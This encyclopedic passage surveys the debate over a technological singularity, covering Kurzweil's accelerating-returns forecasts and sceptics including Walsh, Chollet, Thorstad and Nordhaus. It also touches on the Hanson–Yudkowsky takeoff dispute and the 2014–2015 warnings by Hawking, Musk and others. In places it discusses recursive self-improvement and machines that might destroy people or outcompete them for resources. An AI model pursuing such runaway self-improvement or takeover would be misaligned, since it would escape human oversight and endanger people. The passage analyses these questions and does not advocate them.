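They disagreed less about speed than the nickname suggests. By Hanson's figures, as Hutter reports them, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If machine intelligence brought a change on the same scale, the economy might double every month or even every week. Monthly doubling would multiply output by about 4,000 in a year. Hanson therefore accepted that growth could be explosive, and rejected only the idea that it would happen inside one project while the rest of the world made no progress.

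That narrower dispute depends on several conditions, which both men helped to list. One competitor can pull far ahead of the others if a few crucial choices decide the quality of its product, if its rivals cannot see or copy what it does, and if early success makes later success easier. Yudkowsky added how quickly a competitor can turn its output into its own resources or structure, and said that most of his case rested on it. Hanson was not sure he understood this condition, and did not see why it would give an AI a bigger lead than a team of people with good tools. Yudkowsky later had much the same argument with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that growth would be gradual, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts.

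The argument depends most on the proportionality thesis. A critic who grants that AI will reach the human level, and that better methods will soon take it further, can still expect progress to fade if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If the thesis holds over even a hundred generations or so, Chalmers needs only the absence of defeaters to conclude that superintelligence will follow, and the remaining dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky is over who would get there first. The thesis concerns how much new research ability a given amount of research ability will produce, so philosophers cannot settle it by definition, and neither Chalmers in 2010 nor Bostrom in 2014 had a measurement of that.

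## The singularity as the outcome of steadily accelerating technology

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, began tracking technological trends in the 1970s after he noticed that most inventions fail because of bad timing. His idea of the singularity started from the history of technology, which he thought had always been speeding up, rather than from a machine that redesigns itself. He believed he already had measurements of this acceleration in a century of figures on the price of computing. He took the singularity to be where the acceleration leads, and he looked forward to it. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalled that he often appeared as the optimist beside a pessimist, the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted people to give up some lines of research altogether. Kurzweil rejected that remedy, but he usually ended up defending Joy's view that the dangerous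 technologies were possible.

### A law and its curves

Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" states that an evolutionary process uses the results of each stage to produce the next, so its pace increases exponentially. He applied this to both biological evolution and technology. Any single method follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all as it nears its limits. He argued that engineers will have found another method by then, and that the successive S-curves together produce continuing exponential growth.

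Kurzweil's best evidence concerns computing. He plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy on 49 machines, starting with the equipment for the 1890 US census. The figure doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend ran through five technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so it was older than Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend. The Yale economist William Nordhaus, who doubted Kurzweil's conclusion, found a similar trend. His 2015 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* estimated that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2012.

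People easily underestimate accelerating trends. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gave the example of biochemists who doubted in 1990 that anyone could sequence the human genome in 15 years, having just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. At that rate, the whole genome would have taken 10,000 years. If the yearly output doubles every year, it takes between 13 and 14 years, and the project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

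Kurzweil also offered a small mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys, *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *N* the amount people spend on computing. Then

*V* = *aW* and d*W*/d*t* = *bNV*.

If spending is constant, knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. If spending grows exponentially, the growth rate does too, and the result is "doubly exponential" growth. (The solution Kurzweil printed simplifies to an exponential of *t*², which is slower, but his assumptions do give a double exponential.) The first equation assumes that each addition to knowledge improves computers by the same amount, however much engineers already know. Kurzweil called this assumption conservative, because separate inventions often multiply each other's effects. But the model leaves out the possibility that new knowledge becomes harder to find, as critics of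 the intelligence explosion expect. Its extra acceleration comes entirely from rising spending, which cannot outgrow the world economy for ever.

The argument is much weaker for technology in general than for computers. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have applied each decade's final rate to the whole decade, since 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is nearer 15,000. The larger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring overall progress. Engineers can count calculations per dollar, but they have no similar way to combine the World Wide Web and a new vaccine in one total.

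### A singularity without infinity

Kurzweil did more than anyone else to popularise the word "singularity", but he did not predict one in the mathematical sense. A doubly exponential quantity might run 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million, with the number of zeros doubling at each step. It soon becomes enormous but is finite on every date. Ord notes that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil preferred an equation that produces this kind of growth, d*A*/d*t* = *kA* log *A*, to steeper ones that reach infinity at a fixed time. Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

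In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can see only with difficulty, and not to a point of infinite density. He thought people could still say meaningful things about what lay beyond, whereas Vinge had stressed how little they could know. The transition Kurzweil described would also be more gradual than an intelligence explosion. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, his notes for a conference that year, lists Kurzweil's book as an example of a "soft takeoff", Vinge's term for a slow transition that may have no clear beginning or end.

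### 2029, 2045 and the merger

Kurzweil's two best-known predictions are that by 2029 an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being ..." (quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2025), and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with the intelligence they have created.

The second date comes from the computing curve. Kurzweil put the capacity of a human brain at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023, and to buy the equivalent of all human brains together around 2049. In the 2005 book, he calculated that by the mid-2040s a trillion dollars a year would buy about a billion times the capacity of the whole human race, which is why he chose 2045. He argued that even a large error in the brain estimate would move the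 dates by only a few years, because the curve is so steep. That is true of the hardware, but the date for the singularity also depends on how large an increase he considered big enough, and he could as easily have chosen a thousandfold or a trillionfold increase.

Kurzweil was optimistic because he expected people to merge with their machines. He thought that by about 2030 robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the brain's capillaries and scan it from inside. People would add machine intelligence to their own and live as long as they wanted. After the singularity, he wrote, there would be no distinction between human and machine, so the question of which would rule the other hardly arises. He still regarded the result as a human civilisation, because people are the species that tries to exceed its limits. For those who chose to stay as they were, the superhuman minds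 would be "their transcendent servants", able to satisfy them with a trivial part of their power. Kurzweil also wrote that the singularity would increase people's power to do harm. But apart from the superhuman minds' human origin, he gave little reason why they should go on serving people so far below them.

His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps the law, the merger and both dates. It mainly changes how he expected machines to acquire the software of intelligence. In 2001 he had mentioned large neural networks that learn by reading, but he thought the most compelling method was to scan the brain and copy its design. By 2024 such networks were doing much of what he had hoped for, and he treated them as the main method.

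### Milestones and who chose them

Kurzweil extended his curve back to the origin of life with a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The chart plots how long ago each great event happened against the time until the next one, from the two billion years between the first life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. On logarithmic scales, the points form a roughly straight line. To show that this did not depend on his own choice of events, Kurzweil combined 15 lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same line. He also used 28 "canonical milestones" that the physicist Theodore Modis had distilled from 13 of the lists.

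Modis became one of Kurzweil's sharpest critics. Modis's own method assumed that all the milestones were equally important and measured the growth of complexity by the spacing between them, so it automatically showed complexity rising faster wherever a list was crowded. The 15 lists were not fully independent, as two were Modis's own. He also objected that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential for ever. An S-curve looks exponential at first, and when he fitted one to the milestones, he concluded that the rate of change was already near its peak. Kurzweil often said that technology was reaching the "knee" of its curve, after which growth would explode. Modis replied that an exponential has no knee, and that if the curve is really an S, a quantity at the apparent knee has only about a hundredfold growth left.

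The line on the chart may show only how people remember history. Suppose a historian lists a few events from about 1,000 years ago, a few from 100 years ago and a few from 10 years ago. The gaps between events will shrink in proportion to their distance from the present, which is all a straight line on this chart requires. A historian who did the same in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1900. Kelly made much the same objection in the essay that Kurzweil answered, and for that reason titled it "The Singularity Is Always Near". The computing data do not have this problem, because nobody has to judge which calculations were important.

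### Paul Allen's complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the forecast in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. Scientists could develop it by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch, but he thought all three unlikely by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly, he argued, and meets a "complexity brake" because the more researchers learn, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, since even a perfect scan is useless to someone who does not know how the parts behave. He thought AI research was far from its goal and subject to the same brake.

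Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had apparently not read the book whose title he was parodying. He argued that the brain's design cannot be as complicated as the brain, because it comes from a genome that compresses to about 50 million bytes. He also accused Allen of "scientist's pessimism". Daniel Honan quotes Kurzweil as saying that researchers are struggling with the next set of challenges, so if someone describes the technology ten generations ahead, "their eyes glaze over". Cannon (2011) also replied to Allen, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can simulate a system from scans without understanding it.

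AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts about AI, judged that Allen had not given enough evidence that progress was too slow, since he had no measure of how fast brain science or AI was moving. Allen may well have been right about neuroscience, and nobody has built an AI by copying a human brain. But engineers have since made rapid progress on the third route, which Allen had also thought unpromising, by training large networks on data without a detailed theory of the brain. That success supports Kurzweil's date for human-level AI more than his original account of how people would reach it.

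### Nordhaus's economic tests

If all technology is accelerating, the acceleration should appear in economic data. Nordhaus asked what would have to be true for cheap computing to speed up economic growth, and what signs would appear beforehand. Cheap computing alone is not enough, because people also need physical goods such as food, and factories need labour, energy and materials. The effect on growth depends on how readily information can replace other things, which economists measure by the "elasticity of substitution". If the elasticity is above one, a 10 per cent fall in the relative price of information leads people to use over 10 per cent more of it relative to everything else. Spending shifts towards the fast-improving sector, and growth rises, perhaps enormously. If the elasticity is below one, the slow sectors take a growing share of spending and limit the growth of the whole economy.

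In one of his simulations, which Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes, the number of workers is constant, technology makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six signs of an approaching singularity from his model and looked for them, mainly in American data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the results in the version he published in 2021:

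| Expected sign | Result |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Its growth was slowing |
| Capital's share of income approaches 100 per cent | Rising, but about a century away |
| Capital becomes very cheap | Prices fell only slowly outside computing |
| Capital grows relative to output | It was slowly shrinking |
| Information dominates the capital stock | Its share was rising, but over a century away |
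| Wages grow faster | Their growth was slowing |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. One participant in the discussion objected that his tests use a fairly small amount of short-term data and depend on strong assumptions about how technology changes an economy. The tests are also better at detecting a gradual acceleration than a sudden one. If a few laboratories started an intelligence explosion, it might be well advanced before wages or productivity changed. The tests are therefore more damaging to Kurzweil's case than to Good's. Kurzweil described an acceleration that was already under way, but productivity growth was slowing in these figures. He argued that official statistics miss most improvements in quality, which may explain some of the shortfall.

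### The movement and its investors

Most people who took up the idea in the 1990s were Extropians, a loose group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome ageing and other human limits. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on the group's mailing list, and in 1991 a member coined "singularitarian" for anyone who believed in the singularity. When Kurzweil's essay appeared in 2001, J. R. Molloy copied it to the list in case it vanished from the web. Max More, the philosopher who helped found the movement, was later one of the expert readers of Kurzweil's 2005 book.

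Yudkowsky took the idea from Vinge, as Maisonneuve (2010) recounts, and in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. At first he wanted to bring the singularity about as soon as possible. Within about eight months he had begun to worry that a very intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind, and he started working on how to make one that was. The movement included both Kurzweil, who was confident that people would merge with their machines, and Yudkowsky, who feared that the machines would destroy them.

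Critics called the singularity a religion. The novelist Ken MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" compared it to the Christian belief that Jesus will carry the faithful up to heaven, and the science journalist John Horgan wrote in 2008 that it was a religious rather than a scientific vision. The resemblance is clear in Kurzweil's promise of an end to involuntary death, on a date when he would be about 97. He had also co-written a book on how to live long enough to benefit, and he defined a singularitarian as someone who has considered what the singularity means for their own life. A sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) watched him close the first day of a conference and was reminded of a king coming down after the play to give his judgment.

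Kurzweil took the comparison with good humour, and his 2005 book includes a photograph of him posing like a street preacher, with a placard announcing that the singularity is near. His serious answer was that his forecasts came from data on computing. A comforting forecast can still be correct, but the comparison gives readers a reason to check the parts of his argument that rest on his own judgment, such as the choice of milestones and the date.

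The idea reached investors largely through conferences. The Singularity Summits began at Stanford University in 2006, supported by Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who also gave money to the Singularity Institute. They brought Kurzweil and Yudkowsky together with scientists, entrepreneurs and potential funders. In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis opened Singularity University at a NASA research centre in Silicon Valley to teach executives and company founders about accelerating technology. Kurzweil also knew Gates, who allowed him to print a dialogue between them in the 2005 book.

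At the 2010 Summit, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting an AI company called DeepMind, sought out Thiel, and he became one of its first major investors. Google hired Kurzweil in December 2012 and bought DeepMind in January 2014.

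## The case that an intelligence explosion is unlikely

Many sceptics accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people, and doubt only that each improvement would lead to another of the same size. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) predicted superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but gave six arguments against an intelligence explosion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near* and concluded that a singularity was more likely than not, although he had published much the same objections himself a year before Walsh.

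Sceptics have reached three conclusions that are easy to confuse. Some hold that machines will never exceed people, usually because they doubt that a computer can have general intelligence. Walsh thought machines would exceed people without an intelligence explosion, perhaps because people would have to program much of the improvement "painfully" themselves. Others expect an explosion to begin and then level off, as fast growth usually does. If a machine proved a theorem no human could prove, that would be evidence against the first conclusion, but it would not show that an explosion would follow. An explosion that levelled off at a thousand times human ability would change the world about as much as one that never stopped.

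### Fast dogs and clever people

Walsh first disputed the idea that computers will outthink people because chips are faster than neurons. He wrote that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, and argued that high speed would not produce a superintelligence. Vinge had used the example of a fast-thinking dog in 1993 to warn that a superintelligence would be much stranger than a human mind running at high speed. Human intelligence also depends on years of experience and training, and Walsh doubted that a faster processor could replace them.

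Yampolskiy replied that nobody has done the experiment. A dog's brain is a neural network much like a human one, so with thousands of years of training a dog might learn to play a decent game. He added that IQ tests have time limits, so a faster mind would at least score higher. A better reply is that the people who predict an explosion imagine speeding up a machine that can already do research, and a good researcher would produce far more in a thousand years than in one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Bostrom's suggestion that such a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and adds that better ways of representing problems could improve the quality of its thought. Walsh's argument shows that speed will not make a dull machine clever, but it sets no limit on how much a machine that can already do research could achieve by running faster.

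Walsh's second argument was that believers in the singularity treat human intelligence as a tipping point without saying why. People learned from Copernicus and Darwin that they are less special than they supposed, and he expected them to learn the same from AI. He also asked whether the machine would have to pass the intelligence of the average person or of the cleverest person who ever lived. In a later version published by Scroll.in, he reasoned that the tipping point is unlikely to be below the human level, because people could probably simulate such a machine already and the process would have started. If it is well above the human level, people may not be clever enough to build a machine that reaches it.

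Yampolskiy used the Church–Turing thesis to defend the special status of the human level. Roughly, the thesis states that a person following rules, with unlimited time and paper, can compute exactly what a general-purpose computer with unlimited memory can. This is a weak defense, because a cheap laptop is general-purpose in the same sense and does not redesign itself. A more practical reply is that the human level matters because people now do AI research, and machines that match them at it can join the work in whatever numbers the hardware allows. Walsh rightly pointed out that a similar reply assumes people can build a machine able to start a runaway, which is the point in dispute.

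AI can exceed human ability in fields where a computer can check the answer. In his sceptical 2026 essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already superhuman in games and is becoming so in the most formal parts of mathematics. One of his examples is OpenAI's use of an AI-generated proof to settle the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Such results are strong evidence against the view that AI cannot surpass human ability. Walsh did not hold that view, and the results do not address his doubt about a tipping point.

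### Doing a task and improving the one who does it

Walsh's third argument, which he considered one of the strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being able to improve whatever makes you good at it. By 2016 deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had greatly improved speech recognition, mainly because the networks and data sets had grown. But a program that recognised speech better did nothing to improve deep learning, and every advance in the method came from human work. Similarly, people can learn a new task fairly easily but find it much harder to become better at learning in general, and average IQ scores have risen only slowly over the past century.

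Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. But he called this objection probably the strongest of the six, because nobody knows how much room for improvement there is. That is true even if the definition holds, since a machine could be the best AI researcher in the world and still find little left to discover.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) found a similar gap in Chalmers's comparison of Turing with an average person. He pointed out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. The example therefore compares design ability and does not show that it rises in proportion to intelligence.

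This objection has weakened more than any of the others. Networks that learned by predicting text turned out to be good at writing the software that AI research depends on. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, another sceptical essay, Salvaggio (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic said its model Claude had written 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its software. Salvaggio also reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI assistance was the main reason Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Walsh could point out that people still run the process. Naam notes that in Anthropic's own figures, AI takes part in more than 90 per cent of research and development tasks but completes none of them entirely by itself. The gap between doing a task and improving the system that does it is much narrower than it was in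 2016, though people still have to close it.

### Minds and their surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, went further than Walsh in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so an engineer could not increase it by improving the brain alone. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and said that children who grow up in the wild never fully acquire language. He also argued that people with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world, as they would if the brain mattered most. He thought most human problem-solving ability lies in books, tools and institutions. Civilisation as a whole would build superhuman AI, he argued, and no single AI could then outdo civilisation at building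 the next one.

Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems. He inferred that general intelligence does not exist. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those with no patterns to learn.

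He explained this with coins. A program that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others. A rule that goes back to the eighteenth century does better. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of another head at

(*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2).

The estimate starts at one half, and after 150 heads and 75 tails it is about two thirds. The rule is more general than the fixed guess because it can estimate the bias of any coin and loses very little if the coin is fair. People are more general still, because they notice patterns such as strict alternation that the rule misses. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is more general than people.

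Yudkowsky replied to the point about surroundings that chimpanzees also depend on theirs, yet humans far surpassed them. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It studied no human games, and after three days of playing against itself it had surpassed everything people had learned about Go over many centuries. Chollet's defenders can answer that a computer can simulate Go completely, but not a laboratory or an economy. Yudkowsky saw no sharp line between Go and these real-world settings, but he did not show that none exists.

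Later AI partly supports each of them. Chollet described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, able to play Go or to sort images into known categories. This no longer describes the leading models, which can write programs, hold conversations and prove theorems. But much of the knowledge in these models comes from text that people wrote, which fits Chollet's view that a great deal of human intelligence is stored in culture.

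### Data, hardware and experiments

Benthall tried to locate the limits on self-improvement more exactly. He took one ability that any powerful mind would need, prediction, and modelled it with Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence:

*P*(*H*|*D*) = *P*(*D*|*H*) × *P*(*H*) / *P*(*D*).

Here *H* is a hypothesis, *D* is the data, and *P*(*H*) is the "prior", the probability that the system gave the hypothesis before it saw the data. A system can improve its predictions in four ways:

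- It can calculate the formula more accurately, until the calculation is perfect.
- It can calculate faster, until it reaches the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from a better prior, but only by luck, because it has no evidence yet with which to choose one.
- It can obtain better data, which it has to collect from the world.

Benthall concluded that a machine could not get far by rewriting its own code. It would also need faster hardware and better data, and its growth would slow if these became harder to obtain as it advanced. He admitted that the argument was not decisive. Its main weakness is that he showed limits exist without showing how close they are. Nobody can carry out the calculation perfectly for a complex problem, so there may be enormous room for better approximations.

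The argument from data has also weakened in some fields. AlphaGo Zero generated its own data by playing against itself. Naam describes "highly verifiable" work, including formal mathematics and parts of programming, in which a machine can produce unlimited examples and check its answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Benthall's point still holds for most other work. A program that designs drugs, for instance, needs data on how they affect patients, which takes time to collect.

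In an AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real but said that when one part of a system improves, another becomes the bottleneck. Thorstad calculates that if nine tenths of a process can go infinitely fast and one tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process can go only ten times faster.

Yudkowsky accepted this kind of reasoning in his reply to Chollet. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that AI would then advance perhaps 50 times faster. At that rate, a year of progress would take about a week. His guess implies that only about 2 per cent of the work cannot be sped up, whereas Thorstad's illustration uses 10 per cent. Even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year, so a bottleneck must be quite severe to make the change gradual.

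*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a computer model of scientific discovery to measure how much intelligence helps. An agent chooses from a list of hypotheses, of which a share *r* are useful. With probability *β*, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a useful hypothesis is therefore *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. When useful hypotheses are very rare, this is close to *β*, so a perfect chooser (*β* = 1) makes discoveries at most ten times as fast as an agent with *β* = 0.1. Each test takes the same time however intelligent the agent is. In the simulations, the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish with slow physical tests and 9.4 with digital ones.

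The tenfold limit depends on how Luuk defined intelligence. The agents in the model cannot think of hypotheses that are not on the list, or design one experiment that does the work of five, as a cleverer scientist might. But the contrast between physical and digital work is still informative. Luuk accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields, and most AI research happens on computers, although its largest experiments need a great deal of computing power. The need for experiments is therefore a better reason to doubt sudden advances in medicine or manufacturing than in AI itself.

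### Limits to any mind

Walsh's fifth argument was that intelligence may have a limit. Physics sets some limits, such as the speed of light. Others may emerge from complexity, such as the limit on how many stable relationships a person can maintain, which the anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated at about 100 to 250. Walsh saw no reason to think that the limit of intelligence is either close to the human level or far above it. Yampolskiy replied that it may be so far above the human level that a machine's growth in intelligence would look explosive to people long before the machine reached it.

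Hutter used simple games to study the question. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot play any better, so extra intelligence is useless. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take more computing than anyone could ever carry out, so players can keep improving without reaching it. For the world in general, Hutter used a definition from his earlier work with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. They had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure runs from zero to one. A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it exactly.

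Intelligence has an upper limit on this measure. Hutter did not conclude that this rules out an explosion, though it seems to. He doubted that people are near that limit, though he could not exclude it, and he noted that even a tiny advantage can be decisive, as a fraction of a second is in a race.

Walsh's last argument came from the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program, however fast, can solve every case. Others become harder so quickly that extra speed hardly helps. If each additional city on a delivery route doubles the work of finding the best route, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more. Yampolskiy answered that a machine does not have to solve undecidable problems to count as superintelligent, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. Walsh conceded that the theory mostly concerns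 the worst cases and that AI usually relies on rules of thumb, though he thought these had limits too.

People face the same mathematical and physical limits as machines. These limits are good evidence that an intelligence explosion would eventually level off, but they give no reason to expect it to do so near the human level. Recent AI results have not changed these arguments.

### What would have to explode

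Whether intelligence grows exponentially also depends on the scale used to measure it, an important point that Walsh called a "quibble". Exponential growth becomes a straight line if each step on the scale stands for a doubling. Hutter pointed out that a change of scale can also make steady growth look like an explosion. Suppose a chess program's intelligence *I* rises steadily from zero to one, where one is perfect play. If people measure it by 1/(1 − *I*) instead, it goes to infinity when the program becomes perfect, although the games are exactly the same.

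The choice of scale affects one of Thorstad's main arguments, that intelligence grows far more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess, Go and weather forecasting. But each 400-point gain in chess rating multiplies the ratio of a player's expected score to the opponent's by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in that ratio. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he asks believers in an explosion to say which measure they mean, and why growth on that measure should bring the power they expect.

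Hutter asked who would notice an explosion. If the extra computing power went into creating more minds instead of faster ones, no individual would become more intelligent, though their society might. People watching from outside might see only noise, because information with no redundancy left looks random. He therefore expected a "speed explosion" but was unsure whether anything would count as an intelligence explosion. But he also considered a case in which the machines keep turning surrounding matter into computers. People would then lose the competition for resources, whether or not anyone could measure the machines' intelligence.

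### Diminishing returns

Walsh's fourth argument, diminishing returns, is the hardest to answer. AI projects often find easy improvements at first and then struggle. If each of a machine's gains is half the size of the one before, as in Chalmers's example, the machine will never pass a fixed limit.

Yampolskiy replied that shrinking gains can still add up to infinity. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, whose sum eventually passes any number. This is correct, but the sum grows very slowly. It takes 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved in this way would need roughly 10⁴³⁴ generations to become a thousand times more intelligent, which would not be an explosion unless the generations also became extremely short. Yampolskiy's more useful reply is that a machine that has improved may make more important discoveries,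 so the gains need not shrink at all.

Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen because new ideas have become harder to find in other kinds of research. He compares the search for ideas to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, except that they would find it easier to master existing knowledge, which takes human researchers longer with each generation.

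Thorstad thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict an explosion, because their argument requires rapid growth to continue while intelligence increases many times over. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, whereas in one of Bostrom's models it does so in under 18 months. Bostrom supported that model with the regular doubling of computer power, which he treated as the result of roughly constant effort. Thorstad cites an estimate that the effort needed to keep the doublings going had risen eighteenfold. He also objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries.

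Fast growth often looks permanent while it lasts. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population growth that reached infinity in 2026. Growth has slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations forecast that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Yudkowsky answered such comparisons by saying that the world economy has kept growing exponentially because people find ways around shortages. Chollet had argued that science, the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, advances only at a constant rate, and he later added that it uses exponentially growing resources to do so. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to slow a single machine. He gave no evidence for that explanation, and Thorstad's pond comparison would explain the same facts.

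The strongest reply is that progress can speed up even as ideas become harder to find, if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the problems, and people can copy machine researchers far more quickly than they can train human ones. Whether an explosion follows then depends on which grows faster. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The impressive results of recent years do not settle the matter, because AI companies were also spending much more on computing and staff, and one would expect that spending to bring rapid progress even if each new idea cost more than the last.

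## What Hawking, Musk, Gates and others said in 2014 and 2015

Until 2014, people argued about an intelligence explosion mostly on mailing lists, in journals and at conferences of enthusiasts. Between April 2014 and October 2015, several of the most famous people in science and business warned the public that machines might overtake humans. They disagreed about how and when this would happen and what to do about it, though newspapers tended to report their views as if they agreed.

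### Why the warnings came in 2014

AI had begun to improve quickly. In 2012 a deep neural network from the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. Late in 2013 DeepMind presented a program that learned to play several Atari video games using only the screen and the score, and Google bought the company a month later. According to an explainer on the news site Pressenza, this progress led to the sudden headlines, because AI had reached milestones that experts had thought were decades away just five years earlier.

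A film and a book also helped. *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, starred Johnny Depp as an AI researcher whose colleagues copy his mind into a computer. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018) later called the book's effect on the discussion "outsized". The first of the warnings appeared some months before the book, so the book cannot have prompted it.

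Only some of the statements depended on an intelligence explosion, and few gave a date:

| When | Who and where | Relied on an intelligence explosion? | Date given | Action requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2014 | Hawking and three co-authors, article | Yes, as a possibility | None | More attention to the risks, including research |
| 2–3 August 2014 | Musk, Twitter | No | None | Care |
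| 8 October 2014 | Musk, *Vanity Fair* summit | Partly | None | None |
| 24 October 2014 | Musk, MIT | No | None | Perhaps regulation |
| November 2014 | Musk, Edge.org | No | Five years, ten at most | None |
| 2 December 2014 | Hawking, BBC | Yes | None | None |
| 11 January 2015 | Open letter on AI research | No | None | Research on reliable and useful AI |
| 28 January 2015 | Gates, Reddit | No | A few decades after machines take over many jobs | None |
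| 23 March 2015 | Steve Wozniak, co-founder of Apple, interview | No | Perhaps within decades | None |
| May 2015 | Hawking, Zeitgeist conference | No, he cited Moore's law | Within 100 years | Aligned goals and coordination |
| 28 July 2015 | Open letter on weapons | No | Years, not decades | A ban |
| October 2015 | Hawking, Reddit | Yes | None | Research, starting at once |

### Four scientists and a film

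Hawking wrote the first warning with Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The Huffington Post published it in April 2014, and The Independent, a British newspaper, ran a slightly shorter version, *Stephen Hawking*, in May. The Independent's headline named only him, and other reporters soon called the article Hawking's essay.

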